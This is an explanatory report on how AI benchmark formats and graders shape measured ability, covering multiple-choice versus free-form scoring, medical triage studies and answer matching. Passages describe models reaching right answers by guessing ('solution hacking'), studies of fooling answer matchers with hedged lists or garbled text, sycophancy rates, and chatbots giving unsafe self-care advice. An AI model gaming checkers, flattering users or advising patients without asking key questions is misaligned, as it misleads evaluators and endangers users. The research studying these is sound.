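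The gap is smaller when questions ask for specific facts. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search about the day's BBC News stories in six languages. The correct answers were details such as a city, a date or the number of people transferred between prisons. In a one-day comparison of 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70% to 71% without them, depending on the judge. Random guessing among five options would raise the lower figure to about 76% or 77%, leaving a gap of 10 or 11 points, compared with 19 in the medical study.

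There is clear evidence that a model's absolute score on a multiple-choice test can greatly overstate how many questions it could answer without the options. Subtracting a fixed number of points won't correct this, because the gap varies. It was 16 points on news, 31 on medicine, and around 60 for Gaia on EgoSchema, though the choice of grading method accounted for most of the EgoSchema gap.

### Do the rankings change?

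With four options, blind guessing should shrink a lead in knowledge to three quarters, but it can't reverse it. In the medical study, the larger model from each company led the smaller one by an average of 13.4 points without options. Three quarters of that is 10.1 points, which matches the average lead with options. According to the study, multiple choice makes small models look closer to the best ones than they are, and guessing is enough to explain this effect.

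Two models change places only if the higher-scoring one loses more points than the other and the difference exceeds its original lead. In the news study, the six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever of the three judges graded the free-form answers. All three judges agreed on 805 of the 850 answers. But six models is a small sample, and their abilities differed widely, with multiple-choice scores from 69.0% to 95.6% in the main two-week study. One of the six also answered only 100 questions in the format comparison, while the others answered 150.

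In the medical study, the top four of the twelve models and the weakest one kept their ranks when the options were removed, but the other seven all moved. The rank correlation between the formats was 0.91. MedGemma 27B fell from fifth place to eighth, while GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh. MedGemma led GPT-OSS by 8.7 points with options and trailed it by 1.4 without them. That reversal may have more to do with MedGemma's much shorter replies than with its medical knowledge, but someone choosing a model from the multiple-choice scores would have been misled either way.

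On Huang and colleagues' audio questions, Gemini 3 Flash ranked fourth with options (66.3%) and first without them (54.6%). Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus dropped from first (74.6%) to second (50.8%) when the options were removed. The two tests also differed in scoring, because the free-form rubrics gave partial credit and rewarded supporting details with accurate times.

Chandak and colleagues also found that rankings changed when they replaced multiple choice with answer matching on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Some commercial chat models rose, while some open models that had done well with options fell. The researchers had first selected questions specific enough to answer without options, so vague questions are a less likely explanation here than in the medical study.

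These results conflict less than they seem to. Multiple choice usually separates strong models from weak ones correctly, and most changes in rank are among models with similar scores. The news study is good evidence that an entire ranking can survive removing the options, but not that a lead of two or three points will. Benchmark users often care about those small leads, because the best models tend to have similar scores.

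### Individual questions

A ranking can stay the same even if a model gets different questions right in each format. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested this with real patients' cases, most of them with X-rays or other scans. Doctors graded the answers of seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Six of the cases appeared in both formats, which gave 42 pairs of verdicts:

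| | Passed as free-form | Failed as free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Passed as multiple choice | 2 | 6 |
| Failed as multiple choice | 10 | 24 |

The verdict changed between formats in 16 of the 42 pairs, or 38%. In ten of these the system passed only the free-form question, and in six only the multiple-choice one, a split well within what chance would produce. Six of the ten came from a single case about a patient's neck, which all seven systems passed as a free-form question and only one passed as multiple choice.

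The share of changed verdicts makes the two formats look more closely related than they were. Verdicts matched on 62% of pairs, but with pass rates this low, chance alone would produce 63%. Cohen's kappa is therefore about −0.04, and leaving out the neck case raises it only to about zero. On these cases, knowing that a system had passed in one format did not help predict whether it would pass in the other.

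The doctors' notes give reasons why scores could rise or fall without the options. A free-form answer could pass by mentioning every reasonable plan, whereas multiple choice forced the system to commit to one. But on a case with several leg injuries, the options helped systems towards a better diagnosis. Four systems passed that case with the options and two passed without them.

Sharma and colleagues collected only one response per system for each version of a case. They also noticed that a system sometimes answered the same case differently on another day, so some of the 16 changes would probably have happened even if the format had stayed the same. The multiple-choice standard was unusually strict, because an answer passed only if its reasoning was sound. This may be why the systems did slightly better without options, with 12 passes compared with 8. The cases were deliberately difficult,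 and agreement might be much better on routine ones.

A model's wrong choices can also mislead. Teachers often use the wrong option a pupil picks to work out what the pupil has misunderstood. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, published in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, warns in its conference summary against doing this with models, because the option a model picks often gives a false picture of the mistake it made. Anyone who needs to know whether a model can handle a particular case, or why it failed, should ask for a free-form answer and read it, preferably repeating this several times.

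### Where multiple choice still works

Multiple choice is the natural format when the real task comes with options. A model that sends customers' messages to one of five departments, or chooses among three treatment plans that doctors have already written, is also given the options in real use, so removing them would make the test less realistic.

Multiple-choice testing is also reasonable for rough comparisons, such as choosing which few models to test further or checking that an update hasn't badly damaged a model's knowledge. Large differences between models mostly remain when the options are removed, and the low cost makes it practical to ask thousands of questions. A small lead may be statistically reliable and still disappear in free-form answers, because adding questions reduces the effect of luck but not of the format.

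Questions whose answer is a number, a formula or a program's output rarely need options, because software can check many of these answers directly, as it did for Raman and colleagues.

In other cases, a benchmark's builders can keep the full test as multiple choice and also ask a sample of the questions without options, as the news study did. With 400 sampled questions and a 30-point gap between formats, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.5 points if few answers changed from wrong to right when the options were removed. Every model in the comparison should answer the sample, since the gap differs between models, and the prompts should allow the same amount of reasoning in both formats. Raman and colleagues also advise writing questions that make sense without the options. "Which of these drugs treats the infection?" depends on the list, but "Which drug is the standard first treatment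 for this infection?" works in either format.

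## Does choosing the right option show sound reasoning or predict real decisions?

Sound reasoning and good decisions in use need separate evidence, though people often infer both from a high test score. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a model that reasons well about exam questions can still make a bad decision when a user leaves out the most important fact.

### Right answers reached by bad routes

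In one chemistry problem, a model must identify a thallium salt that is 81% thallium by mass. One model recalled thallium sulfate, checked that it was 81% thallium, and answered correctly. But it had no grounds for ruling out thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), because it never calculated their percentages.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call this "solution hacking" in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They count a solution as a hack if the answer is right but the model guessed, searched or relied on memory at a step the problem was meant to test. Using a different method from the reference solution doesn't count, and neither does trying candidates if the model covers all of them.

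This definition can also include sound reasoning. Another of the team's examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found six primes with the right product. The team counts this as a hack because the model searched instead of using number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the search proves that the answer is right. The solution is therefore logically sound, although it is poor evidence of skill at number theory.

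To measure how common hacks are, the team had 21 PhD-level experts label 300 solutions to hard problems. It used some of the labels to refine the instructions for a panel of three model judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which voted on each solution without seeing the reference answer. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.45. The panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. Its verdict on a single solution is unreliable, and its overall hack rates are probably too low because it missed more hacks than it falsely reported.

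The panel flagged a much larger share of solutions as the problems got harder. The hardest problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that experts wrote to test the limits of human knowledge.

| Problems | All models tested | Strongest version in each model family |
|---|---|---|
| Easy textbook problems | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Olympiad-level problems | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 26.3% |

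These figures include flagged solutions with wrong answers. Anyone deciding how far to trust a right answer needs a different figure, the share of right answers that the panel flagged. On the two harder sets together, it ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models, five of which are shown here:

| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers flagged | Right and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
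| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

When the team counted only correct answers whose solutions had not been flagged, GPT-5.5 fell from first place to third and Gemini rose from fifth to second. This comparison slightly favours Gemini, which was one of the three judges. Because no model judged its own solutions, a Gemini solution was flagged only if both other judges objected, while a solution from a model outside the panel was flagged if any two of the three did.

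Newer versions usually, but not always, took fewer shortcuts. On a shared set of problems, the share flagged for shortcuts fell from 50.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 20.4% for Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for Opus 4.8.

The team also told three models to avoid shortcuts and let them reply that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest version of this instruction, the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of right answers with unflagged solutions fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost points had come from flagged solutions. The models probably lost the rest because they gave up on some problems they could have solved.

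This weakness remains when the options are removed. The problem about primes had no options, and a model can guess and check a short free-form answer much as it can an option. The flagged share ranged from 16% on PHYBench, a set of physics problems, to 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The team suggests that whole numbers and names of compounds are easier to guess and check than formulas. A right answer is therefore good evidence of sound reasoning on easy problems, but much weaker evidence on the hard ones that separate the leading models. On those, graders have to assess the reasoning as well as the answer.

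### What real decisions require

Even a model that reasoned soundly on every exam question would have shown only some of the skills that a decision requires. The question writer has already done much of the work:

| Part of the decision | In a multiple-choice question | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | The stem states it | The user may describe the wrong problem |
| Generating candidates | The options include the best one | The model has to think of it |
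| Seeking missing facts | The stem usually contains what the model needs | The model has to notice what is missing and ask |
| Weighing costs | The answer key has settled the trade-offs | They depend on the user's situation and on what a mistake would cost |
| Deferring | Declining to answer usually earns nothing | The best reply may be to wait for a test result or ask a specialist |

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test. Multiple-choice questions largely hide this kind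 of error because they list the necessary action among the options.

### One medical case in two forms

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening complication of diabetes that can follow a missed insulin dose. As an exam question, a case might read:

> A patient who takes insulin for diabetes has skipped an injection. The patient is vomiting, thirsty and breathing abnormally, and has abdominal pain. What should the patient do? (A) Rest at home and sip water (B) See a doctor in the next few weeks (C) See a doctor within 48 hours (D) Go to an emergency department now

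The answer is D, and such questions are easy for leading models. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave five models full descriptions of a severe case with four similar options. The models chose emergency care in all 75 trials.

One of four scripted cases in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) opens with a message a real patient might send: "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient takes insulin but doesn't mention it at first. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all replied with home care advice and a list of warning signs. None asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines, and one asked no questions. OpenAI's model suggested bland foods like toast and rice. A patient on insulin who followed this advice and went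 to bed could be in serious danger.

Across the four cases, 9 of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The other three replies, all to a case that opened with "chest hurt", started with emergency warnings and questions. When Hua and colleagues told the models to begin with the questions most likely to change the urgency, none of the first replies gave self-care advice. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines straight away.

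The models did better once they had the facts. Without the instruction, they corrected a dangerous plan, such as sleeping it off, in 8 of the 9 conversations where the patient mentioned one. So the exam question tests something the models can mostly do and leaves out the part they did badly. Four hand-picked cases with one run each can't show how often this happens in practice. Brief advice alongside good questions also isn't always unsafe.

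The exam format also prevents a model from asking a question or giving conditional advice, such as going to hospital if an inhaler doesn't help. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that this restriction changed the advice models gave in an asthma case. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose emergency care in 4, 6 and 0 of 25 trials when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended it every time when they answered in free text. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

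That result did not generalise. The team then tested six models on 60 cases from a published study, which had reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. With the original exam-style prompt, 81.8% of answers were within the range the study's doctors had accepted. The figure was 78.7% when the team rewrote the cases as patients' messages and let the models answer freely, and 84.4% when the models had to answer the same messages by choosing a lettered option.

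The results for the four clear emergencies depended heavily on the scoring. The models appeared to underestimate the urgency in 17% of answers to the exam-style prompt and 50% of free-form answers. But every one of those free-form answers told the patient to get care the same day. The judges, who had to use a four-point scale, recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". Also, 60% of the free-form answers made the advice depend on something the patient should check or report. A test with one message and one reply can't show what the model would have recommended next.

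### Safety tests with and without options

The effect of the format also depends on what a test measures. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form and collected 4,400 answers. The bias test, BBQ, checks whether a model relies on stereotypes, and the sycophancy test checks whether it goes along with the user's opinion. Higher scores are better on every test.

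| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (BBQ) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Removing the options therefore made the models look less knowledgeable but safer. The drop on MMLU is consistent with the differences between formats found in other studies, but three of the 50 questions referred to options that had been removed. Excluding those three reduced the drop from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered in a single call.

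The sycophancy result varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 42.1% in multiple choice to 75.0% in open-ended form, while GPT-5.2's rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%. GPT-5.2 was therefore the least sycophantic model in multiple choice, but Opus was the least sycophantic in open-ended form. One possible explanation is that multiple choice shows the model the answer the user wants. A written answer can also avoid taking sides, which a single letter can't do.

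Gringras used software to extract the letter from each multiple-choice answer, but used a model to grade the open-ended ones. A lenient grader could have produced these differences even if the models behaved no more safely without options. Another model rechecked 30 of the open-ended bias answers and found no lenient marks, but that is a small sample from one of the five tests. The study also didn't compare either format's scores with the models' behaviour in real conversations, so it can't show which format predicts that behaviour better.

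A product can change a question's format without its developer noticing. Most of the study is about scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work, for example by splitting a task into several calls. In 60,112 evaluations of six models, two of the three scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one point. The third, which broke each question into parts and usually left the answer options out of them, lowered it by 7.3 points. In a follow-up on 200 questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

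### Do exam scores predict how well models help people?

The most direct evidence comes from people using models to make a decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what care each problem needed and which conditions might be responsible. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web searches.

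When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

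In conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that lacked necessary information. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, users often left it out of their answers. The models typically suggested about two conditions, and only 34% of their suggestions were correct, so users had difficulty choosing between them.

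Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, it did better than real people, and its results poorly predicted which problems real people would find difficult.

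This is strong evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee useful advice, but weaker evidence that exam scores can't help people choose between models. The study had only three models, so most of the comparison was between medical problems, and one problem had only six exam questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, and the models date from 2024. A stronger model might ask better questions or explain its advice more clearly.

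Later studies suggest that the user's training matters. In *First, do NOHARM*, 101 doctors wrote better treatment plans with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but did worse than many AI systems working alone, often because they left out good suggestions. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a much larger benefit from a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students probably know which facts to give a model and how to judge its suggestions, whereas a member of the public may not.

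### Why exam scores are still useful

Exam scores can help predict which models will be more useful, even if they don't reproduce real decisions. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Some were academic tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and four were meant to represent paid work or multi-step tasks. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another. A model's academic scores alone would therefore allow a good guess at its rank on the work benchmarks.

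A high correlation across old and new models doesn't mean that small differences between current ones will carry over, because newer models tend to do better on everything. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Zhu also didn't compare any of the work benchmarks with results in an actual workplace.

Benchmark scores can be less consistent predictors of particular skills. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that common-sense benchmarks predicted unevenly how well models did on tasks that depend on understanding what people mean. Revised versions of the benchmarks mostly kept the original rankings and didn't predict performance on these tasks much better. Fixing a benchmark's faulty questions may therefore make its scores more accurate but no more relevant to such tasks.

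More realistic tests have their own problems. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapted a detective board game in which players receive evidence in stages and answer open-ended questions. Scores on the game correlated at 0.65 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, so the exam captured only part of what the game measured. But the game had only 37 questions, and only five people played, taking about an hour to solve each case. GPT-4.1 was estimated to be at the 53rd percentile of human players, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 91.

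Testing a model's effect on patients takes far more work. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a model's help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Even after a trial this large, it's unclear whether the model helped. A hospital choosing among twenty models can't run twenty such trials, so it needs quicker tests to decide which one or two to try with patients.

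## How can a free-form answer be checked against a known correct answer?

When a question has one correct answer, a grader has to decide whether a free-form answer means the same as the reference answer. The simplest methods compare characters or words, and the most flexible one uses a language model to compare meanings. Every method short of that makes typical mistakes:

| Method | Reference answer or test | Model's answer | Mistake |
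|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | energy | They are all kinds of energy | Rejects a correct answer |
| Word overlap | June 24, 1896 | June 24, 1869 | Scores this wrong date (0.67) above the correct "24th of June 1896" (0.57) |
| Symbolic equivalence | 3 hours | 180 minutes | Rejects a correct answer |
| Running code | A test that needs a function named get_annotation | A working fix that uses another name | Rejects a correct answer |

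### Comparing characters and words

Exact match usually ignores capitals and punctuation, but it still rejects many correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), people checked 141 short answers from two models. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, but it rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%).

Word overlap gives partial credit. The usual measure, token F1, combines P, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, with R, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer:

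F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

In the date example, "June 24, 1869" shares two of its three words with the reference answer, so P and R are both 2/3 and F1 is 0.67. "24th of June 1896" shares two of its four words, so P is 1/2, R is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57. The measure gives every word the same weight, although one wrong digit in the year makes the whole answer wrong.

Another simple method accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. On the same 141 answers, this cut the number of wrongly rejected answers from 48 to 19 but accepted two wrong answers.

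Strict grading can also lead developers to make a system too cautious. Feng and colleagues used exact-match grades to choose rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence. If the system answered only when it was at least 80% confident, the chosen rules withheld 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than the unadjusted confidence did, but only 7.8 more wrong ones. When the team repeated the study on new questions, the harm was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

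### Checking mathematics and code

For mathematics, software can convert two answers into expressions and test whether they are equal, so it accepts 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. But its rules can't cover every way of writing an answer. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that rule-based checkers may reject, including one that differs from the reference answer only in spacing and one that has ∞ where the reference has +∞. Whether two answers match can also depend on the question, since 0.5π equals 90° only if the question is about an angle.

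*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on four mathematics datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solved problems whose answers were harder to compare. Rule-based checking can therefore understate a strong model's lead.

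Rule-based checkers do worse outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested two checkers on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of them and a model-based one accepted 78.7%, with the most wrongful rejections on lists and text. Gemini surely misjudged some answers, so these figures are approximate, but the difference is large. A compromise that needs little computation is to apply the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a language model.

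Two correct programs may have hardly any text in common, so graders run the code instead of comparing its text with a reference solution. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a problem and the existing code, but not the tests. Its fix must pass tests that failed before the change, without breaking tests that already passed.

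These tests come from the project's own fix and may depend on details missing from the problem description. In the get_annotation example, the description never mentions a function of that name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138 problems and checked for features that the description left out in 18.8%. Because OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for o3, the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but these 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of it.

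OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. Some tests were too weak rather than too strict, so an incomplete fix could pass. Leading models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones, and those passes may be as misleading as failures.

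### How answer matching works

Answer matching keeps the reference answer but has a language model make the comparison. Chandak and colleagues do it as follows:

1. The model being tested receives the question without options and writes an answer. If it is a reasoning model, only its final answer goes on to the next step.
2. Another model, the matcher, receives the question, the reference answer and the free-form answer.
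3. The matcher checks whether the answer contains everything in the reference answer, in any wording. It may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog", but "dog" doesn't match "Labrador". Numbers must differ by less than 1%.
4. The matcher returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model's score is the share of its answers that received a 1.

The instructions tell the matcher not to assess whether the answer is correct, which makes the task much easier. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands reversibly at a constant temperature. The correct answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B calculated only the change in the gas and answered 2.89 J/K. A judge without a reference answer could check the arithmetic, find no error and accept the answer, whereas a matcher only has to compare 2.89 with 0.

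If a question has only one correct answer, judging a response without seeing that answer can be almost as hard as answering the question. Chandak and colleagues found that models judged each multiple-choice option on its own about as accurately as they wrote answers. A grader that is given the correct answer only has to check whether the response matches it, for example by recognising a paraphrase or converting a unit.

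Testing an answer directly works better than matching it to a reference when many different answers are correct and a program can test them. Suppose a model has to produce a graph, meaning a set of points joined by links, in which the shortest route between two given points has exactly three links. A program can measure that route quickly. Matching the graph to a reference graph requires checking whether the two have the same structure regardless of how their points are labelled, which can take much longer. A graph with a different structure may also be correct. Tests of code avoid the same difficulty by checking what a program does rather than whether it resembles a reference program.

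### Agreement with correct verdicts

Chandak and colleagues first tested answer matching on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions, and rule-based software graded its answers. The team treated these grades as correct, and the table shows how well each method agreed with them.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
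| Answer matching, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters thus did far better than a judge with 671 billion that had no reference answer. In ordinary multiple choice, 85% of the errors gave the model credit for questions it couldn't answer without options. Judging each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. This method's low pi shows that it often gave credit for the wrong questions, and that these errors roughly cancelled out in the average.

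No software could supply correct grades for answers written in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded them by hand. For MMLU-Pro, the team first used DeepSeek V3 to remove questions that seemed to need their answer options, which left about 5,500. They drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects, had each of four models answer a different 200, and graded the answers. For GPQA Diamond, they graded four models' answers to all 198 questions, or 792 answers.

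The two researchers also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. Both approved 493 of the MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the GPQA Diamond questions. On these, the larger recent matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two researchers agreed with each other, and small Qwen3 models came close. Judges without a reference answer did worse. In more than 80% of their errors as judges, DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini accepted a wrong answer.

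This comparison somewhat favours answer matching because the researchers, who weren't experts in every subject, also graded by comparing each answer with the reference answer. The study is strong evidence that recent models match answers to a reference about as well as people do, but not that the reference answers were right or complete.

Chandak and colleagues also calculated the total cost of testing 17 models on both benchmarks. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice with DeepSeek V3 as the matcher, and could cost less with the smaller Llama 4 Scout. The matcher added little because most of the cost came from the tested models' own text, and they wrote less without options. When given options, they typically solved the problem first, then tried again or went through the options one by one if their answer wasn't listed. Multiple choice would still be cheaper if the evaluation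 simply took each model's most probable letter without letting it reason first.

### Vague questions and evasive answers

If 493 out of 800 is typical of the 5,500 questions that passed the first filter, only about 3,400 MMLU-Pro questions, or 28%, are suitable for answer matching. Law, history and psychology lost many questions, so the filtered test leans more towards science and mathematics. Benchmark builders can rewrite vague questions and list several reference answers for questions with more than one correct answer.

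A model might also try to get the matcher to accept a vague answer or a list of guesses. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) instructed two models to write long answers, to offer several answers when unsure, or to give the correct answer first and contradict it later. They then compared the scores that four matchers gave these answers with the scores for ordinary answers.

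Offering several answers mostly failed to trick the matchers on GPQA Diamond. It lowered the average score in 20 of the 32 combinations of model, matcher, question type and scoring scale, and raised it in the other 12, but never by more than 0.3 standard deviations. The two largest increases came from Gemma 2 2B, a small matcher that sometimes passed every answer in a group. Matchers were generally stricter when they had to choose between 0 and 1 than when they could give any score in that range.

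However, fixed instructions are a weak attack. A model rewarded during training whenever a checker accepts its answer may discover the checker's weaknesses. Huang and colleagues found that, in mathematics, meaningless text such as garbled characters could fool every checker that wrote out its reasoning, while checkers that gave a verdict directly were more resistant. A checker that works well for testing may therefore be unsafe as a source of rewards.

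### Incomplete reference answers

Even a perfect matcher rejects correct answers that the reference answers leave out. Feng and colleagues used a question about the largest city in Ohio. The correct answer is Columbus, but the outdated reference answers list Cleveland. Another question asks where the character Dame Edna Everage comes from. The reference answer is Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, so "Melbourne" is correct but less specific. Answers that give only some of the items on a reference list cause similar problems.

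The team's remedy, FactForm, uses outside evidence when the reference answers don't settle the matter:

1. A language model searches Wikipedia using the question alone and writes a short factual note. It doesn't see the answer to be graded, so the answer can't influence the evidence.
2. A model judge receives the question, the reference answers, the note and the answer. It records whether the answer commits to one candidate and how that candidate relates to the reference answers.
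3. If the candidate doesn't match, the judge records whether the note supports it, contradicts it or doesn't settle the matter. The judge relies on its own knowledge only if the note doesn't help and the candidate is neither coarser nor partial.
4. A program converts these entries into a score.

| What the judge recorded | Form score |
|---|---|
| Matches a reference answer, or the note supports it | 1 |
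| Coarser, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.85 |
| Different, but correct to the judge's knowledge | 0.75 |
| Partial, and the note doesn't settle it | 0.6 |
| Different, and the judge is unsure | 0.5 |
| Several candidates without a choice | 0.25 |
| No answer, or the note or the judge's knowledge contradicts it | 0 |

A false statement about the thing asked multiplies the form score B by 0.25, even if the main answer is right. The judge also estimates the probability h that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and the final score is 0.9B + 0.1h. "Melbourne" scored 0.98 because the note supported it. If the note hadn't settled whether it was correct, the score would have been about 0.85.

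Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 answers that older systems, including GPT-4, gave to trivia and search questions. They had people look up the facts for 400 of the answers, and 384 of these were clearly correct or incorrect. They estimated that about 30% of the answers the dataset had marked wrong were correct.

| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average points lost on correct answers | Average of the two errors |
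|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 |
| Answer contains the reference | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| Model with reference answers, yes/no verdict | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm does better because it recognizes more correct answers, but it also accepts more wrong ones than the yes/no matcher does. A loosely worded note led it to accept 9 as the Beaufort number for a gale, when the reference answer is 8. It also cost about $0.0034 per answer, compared with $0.0008 for ordinary matching.

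The benefit also depends on the judge. These results used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but with GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's error was no lower than that of the simpler graders on the 285 answers they all scored. Even with DeepSeek as the judge, the yes/no matcher was more accurate than FactForm on answers that the dataset had marked correct. FactForm is therefore most useful when reference answers are old or incomplete, and it may not help when they are good.

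### Use in current benchmarks

Benchmarks with short answers avoid many of these problems by adding detailed grading rules. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 factual questions. GPT-4.1 compares each response with the known answer and marks it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A response may mention several candidates if it settles on one, but a list of guesses with no final choice counts as "not attempted", so hedging earns no credit.

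Numerical reference answers can be given with a range of accepted values. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282 and the matcher accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Under the previous instructions, which required a match to the last significant figure, the matcher rejected 8,333. Adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions. Some ranges are wide. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but the matcher accepts answers up to about 105,000 too high or too low.

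*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also uses answer matching. Its questions had to have unambiguous answers that are easy to verify. Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark, uses o3-mini to extract each final answer and compare it with the reference answer. The company warns that another matcher or prompt could give slightly different results in borderline cases, such as deciding how precise a number must be.

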